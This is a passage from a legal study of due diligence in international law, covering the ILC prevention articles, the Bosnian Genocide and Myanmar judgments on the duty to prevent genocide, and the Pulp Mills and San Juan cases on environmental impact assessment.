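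Either state can then call for consultations under Article 9. The neighbour has no veto. If the talks fail, the state of origin may authorise the plant, though it must take the neighbour's interests into account. Article 10 lists factors for the two governments to weigh:

- how great the risk is, including to the environment, and what means exist to prevent or repair the harm
- how important the plant is to the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the neighbour
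- how far each state is willing to contribute to the cost of prevention
- whether the plant would remain viable after paying for prevention, and whether the company could build elsewhere, use other means or replace the activity
- what standards the neighbour applies to similar plants, and what standards are usual in regional or international practice

The Commission did not rank these factors. It wrote that prevention should not cost so much that the activity becomes unviable. Taken alone, this would favour a plant that can make money only by neglecting safety, so the possibility of a safer site or a substitute chemical is an important counterweight.

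The obligations continue after the plant opens. Both states must exchange relevant information, and the state of origin must prepare contingency plans. In an emergency, Article 17 requires it to notify the neighbour "without delay and by the most expeditious means" at its disposal, and to provide all relevant information. The Commission explained that "without delay" means immediately upon learning of the emergency. A government that never monitored the plant might learn of a spill very late, but it would separately fall short of Article 5, which requires suitable monitoring mechanisms. The duty to notify can also cover emergencies that are foreseen, so a forecast of severe weather can be enough to trigger it.

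If the two states have a dispute over any of this and cannot agree within six months on how to settle it, either can require an impartial fact-finding commission under Article 19. Both states must consider the commission's report in good faith but need not accept it.

### How much care Article 3 requires

The International Law Commission described the duty in Article 3 as one of due diligence, so a state must make its best possible efforts but need not guarantee that harm will be prevented. One of the Commission's examples was the 1986 chemical spill from the Sandoz company in Switzerland, which polluted the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

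Under the 2001 articles, a state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. But it must keep taking appropriate measures to find out which activities are dangerous, and it cannot use its failure to do so as a defence. This goes further than the Corfu Channel judgment, where the Court relied on what Albania actually knew.

The care required is proportionate to the hazard. For "ultrahazardous" activities, where an accident is very unlikely but would be grave, the Commission expected much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. It also considered the size and location of the operation, the climate and the materials involved relevant to how much care is required.

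According to the commentary, what counts as reasonable care "may change with time", and a procedure that is appropriate today may not be appropriate in the future. The Commission concluded that a state must "keep abreast of technological changes and scientific developments". A government that still applies the safety rules of twenty years ago therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that it had not heard of better ones. The Commission did not say how quickly a state must act on what it learns, so the question of when to replace old filters remains open here too.

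The standard also depends on a state's resources. The Commission measured due diligence by the care expected of "a good Government", and expected more of states with developed economies and advanced institutions. Poorer states may be held to a lower standard, but they still have the duty, and the Commission expected every government to have some infrastructure and to monitor hazardous activities.

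This was a compromise on a question that had divided the drafters. Pemmaraju connects it with the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, from a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. The victims were in India, so the harm was not transboundary, but the leak raised the question of whether a developing country should answer for risks that a foreign company understood much better than it did. In 1989 Julio Barboza, then the special rapporteur, proposed that a state should have obligations only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. He later added a presumption that it did, which failed to satisfy many developing countries. The final commentary requires that the state knew or should have known of the risk, without presuming either.

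Members also disagreed about how precise the duty should be. James Crawford and Bruno Simma wanted it to be as specific as possible, while several governments, including Russia, Switzerland and Tanzania, thought that due diligence could be made specific only in a particular context. The articles partly satisfy both sides, because they set out fairly definite procedural steps but leave the level of care indefinite.

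### Risk as probability and severity

Article 2 defines the risk that brings an activity within the articles. That risk includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission explained that the threshold depends on the combined effect of an accident's likelihood and severity.

Three hypothetical plants illustrate which risks the articles cover. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would cost the neighbour 10 billion dollars. The second has an 80 per cent chance each year of a leak that would cost it 12.5 million dollars. Multiplying probability by damage gives an average of 10 million dollars a year for each, and both could fall within the articles. The third has only a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of the same leak, which averages 12,500 dollars a year. The Commission intended to exclude this kind of risk, where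 the probability is very low and the harm is merely significant.

The Commission did not tell states to multiply the probability of harm by its magnitude, and the resulting average can mislead. Deaths and lost wetlands have no agreed price. The first two plants also require different levels of care, because only the first is ultrahazardous.

Geoffrey Palmer, a judge from New Zealand, relied on an early version of the Commission's definition of risk in 1995, when his country tried to reopen its case against France over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The UN Secretary-General's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2013) reproduces his dissent. Palmer weighed the magnitude and probability of contamination against the usefulness of the tests and the cost of precautions. He thought the cost was low because France only had to provide a scientifically verifiable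 impact assessment. The Commission left usefulness and cost out of its definition and put them in Article 10, so a government cannot avoid assessing a dangerous plant or notifying its neighbour by pointing out how valuable the plant is.

A court would judge the risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known at the time. That assessment can change during the life of a project. The Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and noted that new science might reveal a weakness in a structure that everyone had thought sound. What counts as "significant" harm can also change, since people may come to value a resource they once thought unimportant.

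### The limit to physical consequences

Article 1 covers only harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission adopted this limit to keep the project manageable. Without it, a state might have had to notify its neighbours before raising interest rates, because monetary and social policies can also do serious damage abroad.

The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality. In the Commission's example of a weapons depot, an accidental explosion is a physical consequence of storing explosives, but a later decision to use the weapons in a war is not.

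Purely financial harm and the theft of data are therefore difficult to bring within the articles. It is less clear whether the articles cover malicious code that sets a foreign power station on fire, because the damage is physical but arguably does not result from any physical quality of the activity. Pemmaraju thinks that states could progressively extend parts of the scheme, such as cooperation and information sharing, to cyberattacks. This would go beyond the articles' wording.

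He also thinks climate change needs separate treatment because harm is difficult to trace to a source. But customary law may extend beyond the articles. Jutta Brunnée explains in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that the International Court of Justice applied the customary prevention duty to the climate system in its 2025 climate opinion, over the objections of several states. The Court also assessed risk by combining probability and severity.

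### Reception by states and courts

Governments have praised the articles but have not committed themselves to them. The General Assembly commended them to governments in 2007 and has returned to them every three years since. The resolution in the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), adopted that December, commends them "once again", asks for views on a possible convention, and puts the subject on the agenda of the 82nd session, which opens in 2027. In the 2022 debate, Portugal regretted that states were still far from following the Commission's recommendation.

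Despite the articles' reputation, international courts had also rarely cited them. By 2013 the UN Secretary-General had found only five decisions that invoked them, including Palmer's case, which predated their adoption. In another case, over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, Uruguay used the articles to argue that its impact assessment did not have to cover remote or speculative risks.

Pemmaraju, who was the articles' last rapporteur and is hardly neutral, writes that their principles now count as customary law because courts have confirmed their components. Counting citations would understate the articles' influence, since a court can apply the same duty without naming them. But his claim is stronger for diligence, assessment and cooperation than for the whole text, because judicial support for those duties does not make the six-month wait or compulsory fact-finding customary law.

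### The 2025 resolution on areas beyond national jurisdiction

The 2001 articles protect other states, including their ships and platforms at sea, but not the high seas themselves. Brunnée and Schrijver, rapporteurs for the Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International), proposed to fill that gap in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (2023). The Institute, a learned society that elects its own members, adopted their resolution, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, in Rabat in August 2025. The resolution keeps the Commission's pairing of probability and severity and adds long-term impacts, but it differs from the articles in other ways.

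| | 2001 articles | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm occurs | In another state's territory, or in places under its jurisdiction or control | On the high seas, in the deep seabed or in the atmosphere outside national airspace |
| When a state must assess the risk | Before authorising an activity that risks significant transboundary harm | Before an activity, if there are plausible indications that it may cause harm |
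| Whom the state must notify | The states likely to be affected | All other states |
| Who can demand compliance | The states likely to be affected | Any state |
| Where the changing standard appears | In the commentary | In Article 3 |

Article 3 of the resolution provides that the required conduct "is variable and may evolve over time". It depends on factors including the degree of risk, scientific knowledge, available technologies, international standards and each state's capabilities. Where the harm could be serious or irreversible, diligence also includes precautionary measures. The resolution has no counterpart to Article 10 of the Commission's articles, under which states weigh the activity's benefits against the neighbour's potential losses.

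Allowing any state to complain means that damage to the high seas can be challenged even when it injures no particular state. But the resolution does not bind governments, and the Institute said the resolution was meant both to clarify the rules and to develop them. In 2023 Brunnée and Schrijver had themselves found little concrete state practice on preventing harm in these areas, apart from general endorsements and specific treaties.

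## The Bosnian Genocide judgment and a state's capacity to act

The International Law Commission wrote its articles on prevention for activities that a state can regulate. In 2007 the International Court of Justice applied due diligence to killings outside Serbia by an army that Serbia did not control. It held Serbia responsible for failing to use its influence over the killers.

### Srebrenica and the claims against Serbia

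Bosnia and Herzegovina became independent from Yugoslavia in 1992, and war broke out among its Muslims, Serbs and Croats. The Bosnian Serbs set up their own republic, with an army under General Ratko Mladić. The government of what remained of Yugoslavia, in Belgrade, gave that army weapons and money and paid some of its officers. On 11 July 1995 Mladić's troops took Srebrenica, a Muslim enclave that the UN Security Council had declared a safe area. Over the following days they killed more than 7,000 men and boys.

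Bosnia sued Yugoslavia in 1993. Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) note in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* that this was the first time one country had sued another for breaching the Genocide Convention. That 1948 treaty defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. In Article I, states undertake to prevent and punish the crime. By the time of the judgment, Serbia was the only remaining respondent.

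In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice first considered whether Serbia itself had committed genocide and held, by thirteen votes to two, that it had not. The Court found that the Srebrenica killings were genocide but were not attributable to Serbia. Mladić's army was not an organ of the Serbian state or completely dependent on it, and Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed the massacre or had effective control over the operation.

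The Court also rejected a claim of complicity, by eleven votes to four, because Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade knew of the killers' genocidal intent when it supplied them. The judges thought the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica was made around 12 or 13 July, after the town had fallen.

Bosnia struggled to prove its case partly because Serbia had blacked out passages in the records of its Supreme Defence Council. Bosnia asked the Court to demand complete copies, but the Court declined. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, argued in dissent that it should at least have drawn inferences more freely, as it had against Albania in the Corfu Channel case.

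Serbia could still be responsible for its own inaction. The Court held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached the duty to prevent genocide.

### What the duty to prevent requires

The Court held in paragraph 430 that the duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct. A state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide as far as possible. It is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that were within its power and might have contributed to prevention. Judges must assess this on the facts of each case.

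The first factor is the state's "capacity to influence effectively" the people who are committing genocide or are likely to. This capacity depends on the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with the main actors. It also depends on what international law allows the state to do, so a neighbouring state with a large army cannot be at fault for failing to launch an unlawful invasion.

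Serbia's duty was demanding by this measure. The Court considered Serbia's influence over the Bosnian Serbs to be unlike that of any other party to the Convention, because of the political, military and financial links between them. Those links had weakened somewhat by July 1995 but were still very close. The Court had also ordered Yugoslavia in 1993 to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide.

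The duty to act arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. It could therefore bind Serbia even if Serbia did not know of the plan to kill the men. In April 1993 its president, Slobodan Milošević, had told the negotiator David Owen that he feared a bloodbath if Bosnian Serb troops entered Srebrenica. On 14 July 1995, with the killings under way, the European Union's negotiator Carl Bildt pressed Milošević to obtain access for the Red Cross. Milošević replied that he did not control the matter. The judges found this claim hard to reconcile with Belgrade's known influence, and they found no sign that Belgrade had tried to do anything.

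This made the case easy on the facts. A government that had made two phone calls and threatened to stop paying Mladić's officers would have been much harder to judge, and the word "manifestly" suggests that the Court would have allowed it some latitude. *Separate opinion of Judge Ranjeva* reads the Convention as giving states some choice of means but requiring them to act, so passivity or indifference is itself a breach.

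The Court said it did not intend to set a standard for every treaty that requires states to prevent something. *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* (Gattini, 2007) notes this professed self-restraint. A lawyer who wants to measure a state's duty to prevent pollution or hacking by its capacity to influence others therefore needs a further reason to think that measure applies.

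### Efforts that would have failed

The Court held that a state in Serbia's position cannot avoid a finding of breach by proving that nothing it could have done would have stopped the massacre. It noted that this would be difficult to prove, and reasoned that several states acting together might succeed where one would fail.

Suppose three governments each supply a third of a militia's fuel, and the militia can operate on two-thirds of its supply but not on one-third. Each government can truthfully say that cutting off its own share would not have stopped the militia. If that were a defence, all three could keep supplying fuel, although any two of them could have stopped the militia by cutting off their shares. Under the Court's rule, this is not a defence, but states are only required to take measures that might have contributed to prevention.

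The rule also suits a duty that governments must perform before they know the outcome. Milošević could not know on 12 July whether Mladić would give in to a threat. A court that accepted proof of futility years later would excuse him on grounds he did not have at the time.

### Breach only if genocide occurs

The Court also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide, or a related act such as an attempt, actually takes place. This condition fits less easily with an obligation of conduct. If two governments ignore equally serious warnings but such an act follows in only one case, only the government in that case is responsible.

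The judges relied on Article 14(3) of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, under which a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. The rule is a remnant of Roberto Ago's separate class of duties to prevent an event. But if the duty is to make an effort, a state would seem to breach it as soon as it fails to make that effort. Marco Longobardo examined this difficulty in *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result* (EJIL: Talk!, 2019).

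The Court held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. This condition may have more to do with judicial restraint than with negligence law, since without it judges would have to decide how close to genocide a situation had come. Negligence law offers a partial defence of the condition, because a careless driver who hits nobody owes nothing. But a driver is liable only for injuries the carelessness caused, whereas the Court did not require that the state's inaction had made any difference to the genocide.

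A state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide was committed. This rule was decisive in 2015, when the Court ruled on claims that Croatia and Serbia had brought against each other. The Court found that forces on both sides had committed acts of the kind listed in the Genocide Convention, but without the intent to destroy a group. Since there was no genocide, the claims of failure to prevent it also failed, and the judges did not need to examine what either government had done to restrain its forces.

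### Why Serbia paid nothing

The Court did not award Bosnia any compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre. Compensation required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between Serbia's breach and the harm (para. 462). To find that link, the judges had to be able to conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. They could not conclude this because, although Serbia had significant means of influence, nobody had shown that these would have been sufficient. The Court declared the breach in its judgment and treated that declaration as appropriate satisfaction, a form of reparation for injury that money does not cover.

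Serbia therefore could not escape responsibility by proving that its efforts would have failed. The futility argument did defeat Bosnia's claim for compensation, because Bosnia had the burden of proving that those efforts would have worked. In the example of the three fuel suppliers, every government would be in breach, but none would have to pay compensation if this test were applied strictly.

In the Corfu Channel case, by contrast, the Court ordered Albania in December 1949 to pay £843,947 for failing to warn ships of a minefield. Causation was not a serious obstacle because warned ships could have stayed out of the minefield, whereas Mladić might have ignored Belgrade. The more the harm depends on someone else's free decisions, the harder it is to prove what proper effort would have achieved.

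French law, for example, deals with this uncertainty by compensating patients for a lost chance. If a doctor's negligence deprived a patient of a 30 per cent chance of recovery, the court can award a share of the loss without deciding whether the patient would have recovered. The International Court of Justice did not try to estimate the chance that pressure from Belgrade would have saved lives. Any estimate would have been speculative, but it is also speculative to assume that the chance was zero.

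The Court took a different approach in 2022, when it assessed what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in the war there. Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri and had failed in its duty of vigilance over the armed groups there. The judges held that Uganda had to show that this failure did not cause a particular injury in Ituri. They awarded 325 million dollars in all, including sums for harm outside Ituri and for looted resources. An occupying power has authority over the territory, so it is fairer to place the burden on it than on a state with influence from across a border. The 2007 ruling on compensation is therefore weak authority for the view that states never pay for failures of diligence.

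### Influence as a measure of duty

Because the duty to prevent genocide depends on a state's capacity to influence events, it reaches much further than the duties in the Island of Palmas and Corfu Channel cases, which concerned a state's own territory and waters. Article I of the Genocide Convention has no territorial limit, and the Court read it as applying wherever a state is able to act. A distant government that arms one side may therefore have a heavier duty than a neighbour with no links to either side.

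Some judges thought this went too far. Peter Tomka of Slovakia would have limited a state's duty abroad to situations where it has jurisdiction or control. Leonid Skotnikov of Russia complained that the majority had replaced control with a subjective notion of influence that the law can hardly measure. He had a point, because distance and political links have no common scale, and the Court did not say how much influence is enough to create a duty. But under a test of control, a separate duty to prevent would have added little, because if Serbia had controlled the killers, their acts would have been attributable to it anyway.

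Monica Hakimi's *State Bystander Responsibility* (2010) offers a more structured account. It argues that whether a state must protect people from a third party depends on the state's relationship with that party and on the kind of harm. The relationship explains why it made more sense to hold Serbia responsible than a wealthy state with no connection to Mladić, which might have had the money to help but no particular influence over him.

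A standard based on capacity imposes heavier duties on powerful states. Climate law also differentiates duties according to states' capabilities, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea preferred equal standards for states that sponsor seabed mining. A capacity-based standard might, however, allow a state to reduce its duties by staying weak or uninformed. For example, a government that closes its intelligence office will receive fewer warnings, and one that never builds ties with an armed group will have less influence over it.

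The words "should normally have learned" prevent a state from relying on ignorance of a widely reported danger. They are less useful against a risk that only a good intelligence service would have found, and the Court didn't say that states have to acquire such a service.

A government's lack of capacity is a better excuse for failing to prevent harm abroad than for failing to prevent it at home. At home, under the *Alabama* award and the International Law Commission's articles, neither inadequate statutes nor poverty fully excuses a government. No comparable rule requires a government to gain influence over foreign militias. Such a rule would be strange, because governments usually gain that influence by arming them. A government that cuts ties with a militia it supplies loses influence over it, but cutting ties may also be the most effective pressure the government can apply.

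### Later cases, up to the Myanmar judgment

The requirement to use only lawful means became important after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and alleged that it was stopping a genocide there. In its order of 16 March 2022, the Court repeated that a state must stay within international law when it acts to prevent genocide, and doubted that the Convention permits the unilateral use of force in another state for that purpose. In 2024 it ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's complaint about the use of force.

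Nicaragua then tried to apply the duty to an arms supplier. It asked the Court to order Germany to stop military aid to Israel during the war in Gaza, partly on the ground that Germany was failing to prevent genocide. In April 2024 the judges refused by fifteen votes to one, noting that Germany had a licensing process and that the value of the licences had fallen sharply. But they let the case continue and restated the duty to use all means reasonably available. The order did not decide how much influence an arms supplier has or how it must use that influence.

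On 19 November 2026, the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. In January 2020, it had ordered Myanmar to "take all measures within its power" to prevent genocide (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*). According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the judges also held, by the same vote, that Myanmar had breached the duty to prevent genocide because it did nothing to hold back civilians who joined its forces' attacks. Amos (2026) reports in *The Court Finally Said the Word* that they found Myanmar knew or should have known of a serious risk.

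Myanmar's influence was easier to measure than Serbia's in the Bosnian case, since the civilians were on Myanmar's own territory and next to its own soldiers. The remedies also differed. As Hofbauer and Janig explain in EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), the Court ordered restitution and, where that is impossible, compensation. Myanmar's own forces had carried out much of the killing, so the victims' case for compensation did not depend on guessing whether someone else would have obeyed the state.

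The six dissenters were not convinced that Myanmar's forces intended to destroy the Rohingya. Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), writes that the majority kept the strict standard of proof from the Bosnian case but treated the evidence more flexibly. If the Court continues to do so, it may find genocide more readily, and other governments would then be more exposed to claims that they failed to prevent it.

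The judgment may also have changed the rule that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads it as recognising that a state may be in breach once there is a serious risk of genocide. Myanmar would have been in breach under either rule, because the Court found that genocide had taken place. The difference would matter to a state that ignored clear warnings of a massacre, if the massacre never happened or the judges could not agree on the killers' intent.

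## Pulp Mills and the duty to assess environmental impact in advance

The judges in the Bosnian case had to assess everything Serbia did or failed to do, without a list of steps it should have taken. For projects that might damage a neighbour's environment, the International Court of Justice has identified one step that a government must take in advance. It must carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of the project's likely effects on the environment. The Court recognised this duty under general international law in 2010, in a dispute over a pulp mill.

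### The dispute over the mills

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two governments signed a treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, that gave a joint commission, CARU, a central role in managing the river. A government planning a large project must first inform CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether the project might cause significant damage to the other country. If it might, or if CARU cannot decide, the government must send the other government the technical data through CARU. The other government has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two governments negotiate for up to another 180 days, after which either can go to the Court.

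Uruguay skipped most of the required procedure when it authorised two pulp mills near the town of Fray Bentos, one for the Spanish company ENCE in October 2003 and one for the Finnish company Botnia in February 2005. The Administrative Commission of the River Uruguay (CARU) had asked for information several times and received only a public summary of the assessment for ENCE's mill. Argentina received the assessments after Uruguay had authorised the mills.

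Argentina sued in May 2006 and asked the judges to halt construction. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, groups of Argentine citizens blockaded a bridge between the two countries that November, and Uruguay asked for an order to end the blockade. The Court refused both requests. ENCE abandoned its site, but the Botnia mill began production in November 2007. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, describes the mill as one of the largest in the world.

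The International Court of Justice (2010) held, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to inform CARU, notify Argentina and negotiate before authorising the mills. It also held, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the river.

Uruguay argued that the companies had told CARU about their plans, but the Court held that the treaty placed the duty to inform CARU on the state. Uruguay also could not rely on having followed its own regulations, because a state cannot use domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, notes that the Court linked notification of new projects to the customary duty of due diligence. A government that does not inform its neighbour loses the chance to learn about risks the neighbour would have noticed.

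Argentina won on procedure but received only a declaration of the breach, which the Court considered sufficient satisfaction. Argentina had wanted Uruguay to dismantle the mill and pay for losses to tourism and farming. The Court refused because the treaty gave Argentina no veto and Uruguay had been free to build once the negotiations failed in February 2006.

### What due diligence required of Uruguay

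In paragraph 101 the Court traced the customary duty of prevention to the due diligence that a state owes in its own territory, and quoted the Corfu Channel judgment. It added that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities that cause significant damage to another state's environment. The Court did not apply this phrase literally, which would have required every feasible measure. Both governments agreed that the Botnia mill could have had a further stage of wastewater treatment, but the Court did not find Uruguay negligent for leaving it out. The standard it applied was closer to "all appropriate measures", a phrase it used later in the judgment.

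In paragraph 187, the Court held that a duty to adopt and enforce regulatory or administrative measures is an obligation of conduct. It rejected Argentina's argument that the treaty's articles on ecological balance and pollution imposed obligations of result.

Under paragraph 197 of Pulp Mills, due diligence requires a state to have appropriate rules, enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance" and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them.

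The 1975 treaty did not expressly require an environmental impact assessment, but in paragraph 204 the Court read that requirement into the treaty's duty to protect the river. It relied on its 2009 San Juan judgment, which held that the parties to a treaty may intend a term's meaning to evolve. The Court found that states had accepted the practice of assessment so widely that it could now be considered a requirement of general international law. The requirement applies where a planned industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, particularly on a shared resource, and a state that does not carry out the assessment has not exercised due diligence.

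The Court cited no survey of state practice to support this finding. It hardly needed one to decide the case, because Uruguay accepted that it had to assess the mill and disputed only what the assessment had to contain. But the finding mattered well beyond the River Uruguay, because neighbouring states without a treaty like the one between Argentina and Uruguay could now invoke a duty to assess environmental impact.

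Uruguay largely won on the content of the assessment. Under paragraph 205 of the judgment, each state decides what the assessment must cover, either in its legislation or when it authorises the project. The state must consider the project's nature and size, its likely harm to the environment, and the need for due diligence in carrying out the assessment. It must complete the assessment before the project goes ahead and, where necessary, monitor the effects throughout the project's life.

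### The mill and the European reference document

Argentina also argued that Uruguay had failed to require best available techniques. The Court agreed that due diligence involves careful consideration of the technology a plant will use. It assessed the mill against the European Commission's December 2001 reference document on best available techniques for pulp and paper. European rules did not bind Uruguay, but both governments treated the document as the industry standard, and Uruguay's authorisation required Botnia to comply with it.

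The mill used the Kraft process, which accounted for about 80 per cent of the world's pulp production in 2001. It bleached the pulp without elemental chlorine and treated its wastewater in two stages. Argentina wanted a third stage to remove more phosphorus and other nutrients. Uruguay replied that this would use more energy and chemicals and produce more sludge and carbon emissions. The Court examined the pollutants discharged per tonne of pulp and found no evidence that the mill fell short of the standards in the European document.

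A figure per tonne is a good test of technology because a mill cannot improve it by diluting its wastewater. The Court then checked the concentration of pollutants per litre and the total discharged per day against Uruguay's regulations and the mill's permit. Its data came mainly from Uruguay's environmental agency, DINAMA, and from EcoMetrix, a consultancy that monitored the mill for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender. Argentina complained that Uruguay had much better access to the evidence, but the Court was not persuaded because Argentina had run its own programme at ten sites and could see Uruguay's reports.

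The measurements were mostly within the limits. On 9 January 2008 the concentration of chlorinated organic compounds reached 13 milligrams per litre, more than twice the limit of 6. But the permit allowed yearly averaging, and the Court had no convincing evidence that the high reading was more than an isolated episode.

Phosphorus was a harder problem, because the river already contained too much of it and the excess feeds toxic algae. Before authorising the mill, DINAMA had estimated that it would discharge about as much nitrogen and phosphorus as the untreated sewage of 65,000 people. In 2008 the mill's wastewater averaged 0.59 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, well below Uruguay's discharge limit of 5, but the river exceeded Uruguay's water quality standard. The Court found no breach. The mill contributed about 15 of the 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus that entered the river each year, or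 less than 0.1 per cent, and Botnia had agreed with the state water company to treat the sewage of Fray Bentos in compensation.

The argument that a polluter contributes only a small share is dangerous on its own, because many polluters could each make it while the river got steadily worse. The compensation plan makes the result easier to defend. DINAMA had opposed any discharge that would worsen a critical pollutant unless the company offset the increase.

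The Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence or that the mill had harmed the river. Argentina therefore lost partly for lack of proof, and the judgment does not establish that the mill was harmless. Two dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, objected to how the Court had handled the scientific evidence.

The benchmark has since changed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 26 September 2014* (2014) set out new conclusions on best available techniques for pulp and paper. European mills had to bring their permits into line by 1 October 2018, according to *Best Available Techniques*, a note from the paper industry association PITA. These conclusions do not bind Uruguay either, but a court that again used the industry's current reference document could expect more of the same mill today than the judges did in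 2010, without any change to the 1975 treaty.

### The road and the dredging on the San Juan

In its 2010 judgment, the Court did not explain how a government should find out whether a project is risky enough to need an assessment. It addressed this five years later in two joined cases about Nicaragua's San Juan River, part of whose right bank is Costa Rican. Nicaragua was dredging the river to improve navigation, and Costa Rica had begun building a road beside it. Each complained that the other had not assessed the environmental effects.

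In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice extended the duty from industrial activities to any activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. The Court also held that before a state begins an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment, it must determine whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour in good faith, where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures. Environmental impact assessment is also part of due diligence for greenhouse gas emissions, according to the United Nations text of the 2025 climate opinion.

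Costa Rica told the Court that it had made a preliminary assessment and found no significant risk from the road, but it produced no evidence of that assessment. The Court therefore considered the risk as it stood at the end of 2010. The road was to be nearly 160 kilometres long, with 108 kilometres beside the river. About half of that stretch was within 100 metres of the bank, and in places the road came within 5 metres. Much of it crossed slopes, and almost a quarter ran through land that had been forest, so rain could wash soil into the water, especially in a hurricane. Internationally protected wetlands lay on both sides of the border. The Court concluded that the project carried a risk of significant harm.

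Costa Rica also pleaded an emergency, because Nicaraguan forces had occupied a disputed area near the mouth of the river. The Court rejected this on the facts, since the road would take years to build and gave access to only part of the area, and Costa Rica had declared the emergency after the work began. The Court did not decide whether a real emergency could ever excuse a state from the duty to assess. An exemption in Costa Rican law made no difference, because each state may decide what an assessment contains but not whether international law requires one.

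Costa Rica produced several studies between 2012 and 2015, but they came too late because they examined damage from stretches of road that already existed. An assessment has to come before construction so that it can influence the design, for example how far the road is from the riverbank.

Nicaragua's dredging did not breach the duty. In 2006 Nicaragua had studied the effects on its own environment and concluded that the programme would not significantly affect the flow of the Colorado River, a branch of the San Juan that runs through Costa Rica. Experts for both sides later confirmed this. Since the dredging posed no risk of significant harm across the border, Nicaragua did not have to carry out a full assessment or notify Costa Rica. The Court found separately that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels on Costa Rican land.

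It is unclear whether a state breaches its duty if it makes no preliminary check and its project turns out not to be risky. The Court wrote that a state must ascertain the risk, which suggests that failing to check is itself a breach. But it held Costa Rica responsible only after finding that the road was risky, and cleared Nicaragua after finding that the dredging was not.

Assessment comes before notification, which creates another problem. Because Costa Rica had made no assessment, the judges saw no need to decide whether it should have notified Nicaragua. A government could therefore commit fewer breaches by never learning enough to have anything to report. The River Uruguay treaty gives better protection because it involves the neighbour while the assessment can still be corrected.

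In 2022 the Court kept the threshold of significant harm in a dispute between Chile and Bolivia over the Silala, a small river that crosses their border. It held that Bolivia had no duty to notify Chile of certain works, because Chile had not shown that the works posed any risk of such harm.

### A step that a court can check

Costa Rica breached its duty to assess the road's environmental impact even though Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done significant harm. In the highest estimate by Nicaragua's main expert, the road added 250,000 tonnes of sediment a year. The river already carried about 13.7 million tonnes, so the road's share was at most 2 per cent. Under the Bosnian judgment, by contrast, a state that ignores a serious risk of genocide breaches its duty only if genocide follows.

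The difference arises because an assessment is a fixed step, and judges can check whether a state took it in time by comparing two dates. In that respect the duty works like an obligation of result. It is still part of a wider obligation of conduct, because a state that assesses a factory properly but then never inspects it has not been diligent.

But a breach that is easy to prove may have only minor consequences for the state. As in Pulp Mills, the Court granted only a declaration, in this case that Costa Rica had acted wrongly. Costa Rica did not have to remove the road or pay Nicaragua compensation, though it still had to assess any further works that carried a risk of significant harm. A government that wants to build quickly might accept those consequences and skip the assessment.

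### Whether a poor study is enough

Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice’s Judgement of 20 April 2010*, welcome the clarifications on due diligence and environmental impact assessment but have reservations about the judgment. Its most obvious weakness is in paragraph 205, because if international law sets no minimum content for an assessment, a government can commission a thin report, file it before construction starts and claim to have done its duty.

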